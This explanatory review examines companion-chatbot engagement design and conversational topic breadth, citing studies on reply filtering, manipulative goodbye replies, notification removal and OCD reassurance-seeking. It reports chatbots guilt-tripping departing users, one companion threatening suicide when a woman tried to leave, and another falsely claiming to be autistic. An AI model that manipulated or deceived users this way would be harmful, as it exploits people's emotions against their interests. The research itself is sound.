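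Retention on Chai rose when disappointing replies were screened out. This counts against the claim that chatbots work like slot machines, because if unpredictability kept people coming back, the screening should have made Chai less compelling. In another test, choosing replies likely to get at least three stars out of four made conversations about 10% longer. Choosing replies likely to get all four stars made them only 1.2% longer, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. Users seem to have cared more about avoiding bad replies than about getting an occasional excellent one.

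Delaying each of Chai's replies by one second made conversations 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. These delays were constant, so the test doesn't show whether random ones hook people, but the benefit of randomness would have to be large to make up for the wait.

I would not go as far as saying that variable reward plays no part.

Selection both improved the average reply and removed the worst ones, so the tests can't separate the two effects. Requests for a new version fell by about 8% in all three groups, so this drop can't explain why their retention differed. Irvine and colleagues treat such a request as a sign of dissatisfaction, but some users may press the button because they liked the first reply and are curious about the next.

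Chai's tests used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model far weaker than today's, and bad replies were a bigger problem then. Filtering a current model's replies would probably improve retention less. Companies rarely publish tests like these, so outsiders can't tell how much filtering affects retention on today's apps.

### Needy characters and features to unlock

Some features bring users back through a sense of obligation. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues define these patterns as interfaces that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own.

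A needy character is the clearest example of a feature that brings users back. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she really did. Another participant, who used ChatGPT as a companion, told it that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He had wanted sympathy, but he next asked the chatbot what was worrying it.

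Unlockable features give users another reason to continue. On an app called Nika AI, once a conversation passes fifty exchanges, the companion writes a journal entry about it and describes its feelings. A user at exchange 45 might keep going to get the entry, and someone with a dozen entries might be reluctant to leave them behind. No published study appears to have measured how much this feature changes use.

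Chen and Hiniker interpret the behaviour they found as designed for profit. Companies do have that incentive, but a chatbot can send a needy reply without anyone at the company having intended it. A user's instructions can shape ChatGPT's personality, for instance. In the study's most alarming case, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. A user had created the character, basing it on someone with a mental illness in a book the woman didn't know. Character.AI could be at fault for failing to block the threat even if nobody had designed it to keep her. She left anyway, and is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

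### Messages at goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, and its reply may persuade them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps responded to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. They repeated this 200 times on each app.

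| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps average 37.4%, the figure the researchers emphasise. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to about 31%. Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can respond politely when people leave. Among the other five, Chai had the lowest rate, and it had openly selected replies for engagement two years earlier.

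The replies classed as "manipulative" varied widely. About a third suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might also say. Around 13% described physically holding the user back, for example by grabbing their arm.

Most conversations probably end without a goodbye. In real conversations, users said goodbye 11.5% of the time on Flourish and 23.2% of the time on an older chatbot, Cleverbot. If users of the five apps did the same, between 4% and 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. The share would be higher among heavy users, because people say goodbye more often in long conversations.

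De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies keep people chatting by having 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with a randomly assigned message, and people could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these messages, or a neutral reply, in an imagined conversation and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

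| Jessie's reply | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

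The researchers report that engagement after the goodbye increased by up to 14 times. That figure is large partly because hardly anyone sent another message after a neutral reply. The "one more thing" message added 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation, or about 9%.

Curiosity and anger kept people talking, rather than any expectation of enjoyment. The "one more thing" message made them curious, while the more forceful replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. One person, told that Jessie existed solely for them, wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Many others were polite. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving.

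Another experiment found that the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it can work without a habit or much of a bond. None of the experiments measured whether users came back the next day, so they show that these replies prolong conversations but not whether they make users return more often.

The clingiest replies may reduce how often people use an app, since people who read them said they would be more likely to quit. De Freitas warns developers about this risk in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). The "one more thing" message was the exception. It kept people chatting longest without making them more inclined to quit, so a company that cared only about engagement would choose it.

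Some apps also word their menus and warnings in ways that discourage users from leaving. The companion app Cute AI asks departing users to choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly", according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*. Shen and colleagues quote a Character.AI message that warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". One Reddit user called it "weirdly manipulative". Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people change their minds after reading the message.

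### What happened when the reminders stopped

Reminders are easier to study because researchers can switch them off. In *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System* (Bolpagni, Piffer and colleagues, 2026), the five researchers did this while using MINT themselves for four weeks. MINT is a scripted chatbot that teaches short stress-management exercises. It isn't a companion chatbot, and it can't hold an open conversation.

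For three weeks, MINT sent five participants a prompt at 6.15 pm every weekday that either gave them an exercise or invited them to choose one. It also asked about their mood and stress each morning and evening. In the fourth week, all notifications were turned off. Within two days, four of the five had largely stopped using the chatbot. The fifth kept using controlled breathing and deliberate walking when she felt tense, because she had internalised the techniques.

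If the time of day had become a cue, the researchers should have kept thinking of MINT at around 6.15 pm for at least a few days after the prompts stopped. Fifteen weekday prompts were probably too few for that. The notification itself may have become the cue, in which case the habit lost its trigger when the prompts stopped. Or there may have been no habit, and the researchers were just following the prompts. They favour something like this last explanation, and say that curiosity and professional duty kept them going.

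A usage log from a companion app could look like a settled evening routine even if notifications prompted the use. If Anil opens Replika at 10.40 pm on 26 nights out of 30, a researcher needs to know whether the app sent him a notification at 10.39.

During the same month, three of the five also turned to ChatGPT for emotional support without being prompted to. They used it to vent after a hard day or calm down before sending an angry message, often late at night. They liked that it remembered what they said and asked follow-up questions, though some noticed that it could keep them dwelling on a problem. This suggests that people will return to a chatbot without reminders when it gives them something they want.

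A study in which five researchers tested their own group's chatbot, with no comparison group, can't show how companion users would react. It is best read as a reason not to count prompted conversations as habitual. A companion app could run a much better study by turning off notifications for a random half of its users.

### Engagement that users value

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back more often, so they treat engagement as a fair measure of enjoyment. The goodbye experiments are a counterexample, since people stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more. Returning after a month is better evidence that someone values an app than lingering for 82 seconds, but it isn't conclusive, because people trying to quit also return.

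Developers nevertheless have a good case for some of these features. Replika users have complained about having to repeat themselves, and memory spares them this. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study felt cared for when her companion brought up a small detail she had mentioned days earlier. Bolpagni and colleagues found this lacking in MINT. They gave it answers every day and got so little back that one of them called it an "empty box".

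Warmth can be valuable too, although it sometimes depends on fiction. In Chen and Hiniker's study, an autistic participant's companion falsely claimed to be autistic as well and to have had similar trouble with its family. The participant said that this helped his mental health and that the app was worth the $40 he paid.

Reminders are most justified when people have chosen a goal and tend to forget it. Even then, they can come at a bad time. One of the MINT researchers had just sat down to play on his Xbox when a prompt arrived, and he felt that the chatbot was taking away the only peaceful moment he had found. The team recommends sending frequent prompts at first, then phasing them out as people learn to use the techniques themselves.

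A company could test whether users value a feature by giving them control of it. Suppose Replika turned notifications on for half its new users and off for the other half, and showed everyone how to change the setting. If the first group opened the app more often but many of them later switched notifications off, the company would have caused extra use that users didn't much want. If people in the second group switched notifications on, that would support the developers' case that users value them. These choices would be less reliable evidence for users who are already dependent, because they might ask for more notifications and regret it later.

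### Break reminders and the law

Laws so far deal more with reminders than with the features that prolong use. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed that part. New York requires a reminder every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human, whatever the user's age. China's draft rules on human-like AI services, which its internet regulator published in December 2025, went further. They called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and prohibited providers from obstructing people who want to leave. OpenAI has added pop-ups that encourage breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. Shen's team has proposed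 that reminders within the chat that the bot isn't human could also help, according to UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* No published study appears to have measured whether any of these rules has changed how often or how long people use companion chatbots. A three-hour threshold would miss most sessions, since those of regular users rarely last even an hour. Even if California's rule covered adults, Ruth would get one reminder during her four-hour Sunday session and none on a day when she opened the app eight times.

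## Whether frequent conversations return to the same topics

In *AI-RP*, Rupprechter and colleagues write that frequent exchanges often revisit familiar topics without necessarily widening the range, and that this repetition strengthens closeness. Each of these claims could be true without the others. Suppose Anil, the bedtime Replika user, talks about his job every night for three months and also takes up one new subject a week, such as cricket or his mother's knee operation. His range grows by a dozen subjects even though he keeps returning to the same one. If he also feels closer to Replika, the new subjects may have contributed as much as the repeated talk about his job.

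The claim is qualified by "often" and "not necessarily", so a few users who take up more topics would not refute it. Researchers could test whether people who talk to a chatbot more often cover no more topics over time, and whether they feel closer to it because they repeat themselves.

### What Granovetter wrote about strong ties

*AI-RP* supports the claim by comparing chatbots with close human relationships, but it cites a paper about social networks, Granovetter's *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973). That paper defines the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of the tie, how much they confide in each other and the favours they do each other. Its main hypothesis is that the stronger the tie between two people, the more friends they have in common. If Ruth is close to both her sister and a colleague, the sister and the colleague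 will probably meet.

Conversations between close friends could become repetitive because they share friends and tend to hear the same news. Granovetter's *The Strength of Weak Ties: A Network Theory Revisited* (1983) argues that people with few acquaintances are confined to "the provincial news and views of their close friends". His original 1973 paper gave some evidence from 54 professionals and managers who had found a job through a personal contact. Of these, 16.7% saw that contact at least twice a week, while 27.8% saw them once a year or less.

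This reasoning doesn't apply to chatbots. Replika and Ruth have no friends in common, and its model was trained on far more text than her friends have read. So it should resemble an acquaintance as a source of unfamiliar information, however close she feels to it.

A footnote in the 1973 paper is more relevant to breadth. Some anthropologists had taken it as a sign of a strong tie when a relationship had several kinds of content, such as being both neighbours and workmates. Granovetter replied that a tie with only one kind of content can also be strong, but that most ties with many kinds are strong. Kinds of content are not quite the same as topics of conversation. If they were, the footnote would link closeness to breadth, which is nearly the opposite of what *AI-RP* cites the paper for.

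The paper repeats an idea from the sociologist George Homans that people who interact more often tend to feel more friendship for each other. This idea supports a link between frequency and closeness, regardless of what they talk about.

### Two 12-week studies of chatbot relationships

*A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human–Chatbot Relationships* provides better support. Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzæg (2023) questioned 28 chatbot users every two weeks for 12 weeks. They used social penetration theory, which holds that people grow closer by disclosing more about themselves, in both range and depth, as long as the rewards seem to outweigh the costs.

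The participants discussed a wide range of topics, from emotional problems to everyday activities, but the researchers found that this range may shrink as the relationship matures. They also found that talk about daily activities, or play and fantasy, can feel personal or intimate, so someone whose conversations have narrowed to daily activities has not necessarily become more distant.

This is the best evidence for the claim, but it is weak. The sample was small, the participants described their own conversations, and the researchers hedged their conclusion with "may". Some people might also have listed fewer topics by the sixth questionnaire because they were tired of listing them.

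Part of the early breadth may also have come from questions about the chatbot itself, which people soon stop asking, according to *AI-RP*. In the survey of 404 regular users reported in *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), curiosity about the technology made up 31% of the reasons people gave for starting and 21% of their reasons for continuing.

An earlier study by the same group fits the claim less well. Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 Replika users over 12 weeks for *A Longitudinal Study of Human–Chatbot Relationships*. Closeness appeared to grow partly because Replika could interact in a variety of ways, and partly because it met deeper needs for social contact and self-reflection. "Variety" might mean games, role-play and advice more than different subjects, so a user could do many things with Replika and still always talk about the same subject,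 such as a divorce. Still, if repetition built closeness, it would be surprising to find closeness linked to variety.

With 25 and 28 people, neither study could reliably compare frequent users with occasional ones, which the claim requires.

### How to measure conversational breadth

Researchers with access to conversation records don't have to rely on people's memories, but they need a measure of breadth. Counting topics is the easiest, but a count gives a subject that came up once the same weight as one that came up fifty times. Shannon diversity, a measure from information theory, also reflects how evenly a person spreads their conversations:

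H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of conversations on one topic, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means summing over all topics. If someone divides their conversations equally among four topics, each topic has a p of 0.25 and contributes 0.35, for a total of 1.39. If they spend 70% on one topic and 10% on each of three others, the main topic contributes 0.25 and the others 0.23 each, for a total of 0.94.

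These scores are easier to interpret when converted to e^H, the number of equally used topics that would give the same score.

| How conversations are divided | Topics | H | Equivalent number of equally used topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one topic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 4 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 25% each | 4 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 10% each | 10 | 2.30 | 10 |

Amazon researchers were already using this kind of measure for chatbots in 2018. Guo, Metallinou and colleagues (2018), in *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots*, analysed conversations from a competition to build chatbots for Alexa, the company's voice assistant. They counted the topics that each conversation stayed on for at least two turns in a row, and proposed using entropy, another name for H, to test how evenly a chatbot covered its subjects. (By "depth" they meant how long a conversation stayed on one topic, not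 how personal it was.)

They also counted specific keywords, because a chatbot that brings up *Dunkirk* in every conversation about films would bore a regular user. Broad labels also hide detail in what people talk about. If Anil talks about his brother's wedding in March and his brother's debts in April, a researcher who files both under "family" will see no change.

### ChatGPT users whose range widened

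Karnam and colleagues used a language model to help sort conversations from 300 people's donated ChatGPT histories into 40 topics, then calculated the Shannon diversity of each person's topics. The average score rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. They don't state which logarithm they used. With natural logarithms, the scores are equivalent to using 2.7 topics equally at the start and 5.5 at the end. With base 2, which is also common, the equivalents are 2.0 and about 3.2.

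This is only weak evidence against the idea that people who keep talking to a chatbot settle into a few subjects, because the score covers everything people used ChatGPT for. Exchanges in which ChatGPT acted as a companion made up 5.7% of the average person's use in May 2024 and 9.1% by mid-2025. Someone's companion conversations could have narrowed to a single worry while they started asking ChatGPT about tax and recipes.

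ChatGPT also changed when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, just as the rise began. Role-play's share of conversations was 186% higher on GPT-4o than on the older GPT-3.5, and health's share was 33% higher, while the shares for programming and job searches were roughly half as large. GPT-4o's replies also included more suggestions for continuing the conversation. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%, so ChatGPT may have introduced some of the new topics.

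The score also rises with the number of conversations. If someone picks each conversation's topic at random from the same ten favourites, their score will average 0.96 in a month with three conversations, which can cover three topics at most, and 1.71 in a month with nine. That difference is about the size of the rise in the study, even though the person's interests haven't changed. Participants averaged nearly 20 conversations a month over the whole period, but heavy users pulled that figure up, and many people probably had months with only a few. Karnam and colleagues describe no correction for this.

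Labelling errors can also inflate the score. The researchers checked a sample of 50 conversations and found that the topic labels were 70% accurate. At that rate, someone who discussed only one topic might appear to have a 70/10/10/10 split across four topics and score 0.94 instead of 0. Such errors wouldn't make the score rise over time unless they became more common, but they make the starting score of 1.0 hard to interpret.

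The study is decent evidence that people don't generally use ChatGPT for fewer things over time, but much weaker evidence about what they discuss when they want company.

### Copilot users whose range narrowed

In Microsoft's records, by contrast, users' tasks and subjects became less varied over time. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of the general-purpose chatbot Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They divided each person's active days into four equal parts and counted the different kinds of task and subject area in each. Both counts fell by roughly 10–30% from the first part to the last.

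This happened among light, moderate and heavy users alike, so frequent use doesn't explain it. People may have tried Copilot on various things and kept the uses that worked. The researchers call this a shift from exploration to exploitation.

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to GPT models in return for sharing what they wrote. Light and moderate users widened their range of topics, while the heaviest users showed no significant change. Of all these records, this result comes closest to supporting the claim that frequent conversations return to the same topics. However, WildChat identifies people only by their internet addresses, which can count one person as several or several people as one. Hicke and Tomlinson advise caution with its results for individuals.

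They also found that Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individual users did, mainly because new people arrived with different habits. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that use in the Australian part of WildChat broadened towards conversational, reflective and personal topics. Newcomers could have caused that broadening even if no individual user's range of topics had widened.

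People can also repeat themselves while widening their range of topics. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening requests in about 140,000 WildChat conversations by 7,955 people. They converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning to measure how similar the requests were. As people gained experience, their successive requests became more alike. This trend almost vanished when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's conversations, so it wasn't simply a result of having more conversations to compare.

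Yet the same people kept asking for new things. Among 2,032 longer-term users, the number of different kinds of request rose in nearly a straight line:

N = 0.645i + 0.898

Here i is the number of conversations so far and N is the average number of kinds of request. After 20 conversations, a typical person had made about 14 kinds of request, or roughly two new ones for every three conversations. Consecutive requests might still be similar if people work through one subject for a while before starting another. In that case, comparing only consecutive conversations would suggest that these users were repeating themselves, even though they kept making new kinds of request over time.

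Copilot and WildChat users mostly wanted help with tasks. Small talk made up about 2% of conversations in each dataset, so the results can't show whether people return to the same topics with companion chatbots.

### What people discuss with companions

Karnam and colleagues found that role-play accounted for 43.3% of exchanges in which ChatGPT acted as a companion, and mental health for 24.3%. Companion conversations do seem to concentrate on these two topics, but the figures don't show whether users' range of topics narrowed over time, since the shares could have been the same in everyone's first month.

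The figures also combine many people, so they don't show whether most users mix role-play with talk about their feelings or whether one group only role-plays and another talks only about mental health. Long role-play sessions contain many exchanges, so a few enthusiasts could account for much of the 43.3%. The label "role-play" is very broad, and it would cover a person who plays a detective on Monday and a dragon on Tuesday, even though the topic has changed.

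Liu and colleagues found a more even spread when they asked regular users of companion chatbots to pick their usual topics from a list. Casual conversation made up 26% of the answers, entertainment 22%, mental health 14%, future plans 12% and problems with other people 11%. These percentages don't measure how often people discussed each topic, since someone who discusses their depression every night and films twice a year could have ticked both. People also answered only once, so the survey can't show whether their range of topics was growing or shrinking.

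### Why a topic might keep coming back

People will often return to a topic because their lives haven't changed. Someone with a chronic illness or an unpleasant manager has the same thing to talk about every week and would probably raise it with a friend or in a diary too. In that case, researchers can learn little about chatbots from the repetition.

A chatbot's poor memory makes people repeat themselves, as some Replika users have complained, but good memory can also bring a topic back. If Replika remembers that Anil's mother had a knee operation, it may ask about it. People may also explain a recurring topic less as they get used to a chatbot, which would make the topic harder to spot in the records. *PAIR* (2026) reports that in the two-week test of the emotional support chatbot PAIR, one participant cut their opening messages to as few words as possible while keeping the context. Another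 shared less after the chatbot kept giving the same advice, so repetition by the chatbot can also drive people away from a subject.

Users don't always choose the topic. In Karnam and colleagues' records, people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions in 42.3% of companion conversations, compared with 25.3% of those in which it acted as an adviser. Some topics may therefore recur because the chatbot usually asks about them, not because the user favours them.

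People may also find ritual comforting, such as recounting their day each night and ending with the same goodnight. The finding that everyday talk can feel intimate makes this plausible, but there is little direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that people tend to reuse the same openings. Those who wrote "hi" in one of their first five conversations used it in about 21% of later ones, compared with 0.4% for everyone else. Most users were asking for help with tasks, so the same greeting can precede many different topics and isn't necessarily a sign of comfort.

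### Repeated worry and reassurance-seeking

People may also return to a topic because they can't stop worrying about it. Reassurance-seeking means repeatedly asking for confirmation that nothing is wrong. It is common in obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat certain acts to relieve the distress. Each answer brings relief, which reinforces the asking (negative reinforcement), but then the doubt returns.

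Friends and relatives eventually get tired of answering repeated requests for reassurance. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that chatbots remove this limit, because a user can keep rephrasing the question until the answer fits the fear. They worry that this could interfere with exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear without seeking reassurance and learn that they can bear the uncertainty. No study has tested whether a chatbot's reassurance weakens that learning.

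Some people are known to return to the same topics repeatedly with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use, describes people who asked variations of one question over anywhere from 10 to more than 200 exchanges, on subjects such as health, relationships and religion. Some promised to stop and then asked again.

The chatbot in these conversations gave consistent answers and often pointed out that the person was seeking reassurance. Users frequently agreed and carried on seeking it. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* suggests that contradictory answers might keep health worries alive, while Zaboski and colleagues partly blame chatbots that agree too readily. Either could make matters worse, but the reassurance-seeking loops evidently don't depend on a chatbot being inconsistent or ignoring the pattern. The chatbot's constant availability may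 be enough to sustain them.

*Reassurance Robots* (2026) analysed Reddit posts by people with OCD and found more than 25 that mentioned compulsions involving AI. People sought reassurance from chatbots, confessed things to them, or had them make decisions. One person had enjoyed talking to a Character.AI bot as a friend until they began to worry that they had hurt its feelings.

In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) questioned 812 psychotherapy outpatients in Germany, who had not volunteered out of an interest in chatbots. Of these patients, 30.1% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. The odds of having done so were 75% higher among patients with an anxiety disorder, after adjusting for age, sex, education and other diagnoses. Some patients described repeatedly asking whether a symptom could mean a serious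 illness. One who couldn't stop wrote of using the chatbot "really way too much".

None of these studies shows how much of the repetition in companion conversations comes from worry. Most of the people they describe used general-purpose chatbots, and the researchers were looking for problems or studying patients. Dolan (2026), in *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms*, notes that the evidence on such harms is still mostly case reports and early surveys. Reassurance-seeking is a good explanation for some heavy users, but there is no reason yet to assume it applies to most of them.

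Returning to the same topic need not strengthen a person's bond with a chatbot. Someone can repeatedly seek relief from the same fear without feeling any closer to it. Counting topics can also miss repeated behavior. One person in *Reassurance Robots* described getting reassurance, fixating on a new idea in the answer, and then seeking reassurance about that. A topic count would record a series of new subjects, although the person was seeking reassurance each time.

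A topic label such as "health" can miss changes even within one conversation. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a researcher's three-year study of their own use of ChatGPT for panic attacks, points out that an exchange can move from explanation to reassurance to deciding whether to seek care.

### A study of conversation records that could settle the question

A good test would follow consenting new users of a companion chatbot for at least six months from their first conversation. It would include those who lose interest, since a study of only the users who stayed would miss people who left because the conversations had become repetitive.

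Researchers would label each conversation with a broad topic and a specific one, such as "family" and "brother's debts", and record whether the user or the chatbot raised it. People would need to check a large sample of the labels. The researchers could then compare each person's first 20 conversations with later sets of 20, keeping the sets equal so that the score doesn't rise just because someone has started talking more. They could also shuffle the order of each person's conversations, as Zhu and colleagues did, to see how much change to expect by chance.

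To find out whether frequency matters, researchers would have to compare frequent and occasional users both after the same length of time and after the same number of conversations. A daily user reaches 60 conversations in two months, while a weekly user takes more than a year. If their ranges of topics are similar at the sixtieth conversation, experience with the chatbot matters more than how often they talk. If the daily user's range is already narrower by then, frequent use itself may be responsible, or people with fewer interests may be the ones who talk every day. Following people whose frequency of use changes, such as after they start a new job, would help to separate these explanations.

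The researchers would also need to know why a topic returned. Zaboski and colleagues propose counting how many times a person comes back to the same worry. This can be done from records if someone reads them for the underlying fear and not just the subject. The researchers could also ask a short question after some conversations to find out whether the person had wanted news, comfort or certainty. They should log every update to the model, because a new version can suddenly change what people talk about.

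Records alone could not show that repetition strengthens closeness, because people who already feel close to a chatbot may be more willing to tell it the same story again. To test whether repetition has this effect, the company could randomly assign new users to a companion that opens each conversation with an earlier topic or one that opens with a new subject, and let them talk about anything afterwards. Both groups would answer the same questions every month about how close they felt. If the group with familiar topics felt closer after three months, the reason might only be that the constant new subjects annoyed the other group. A third group, whose companion lets the user speak first, would help researchers check this.
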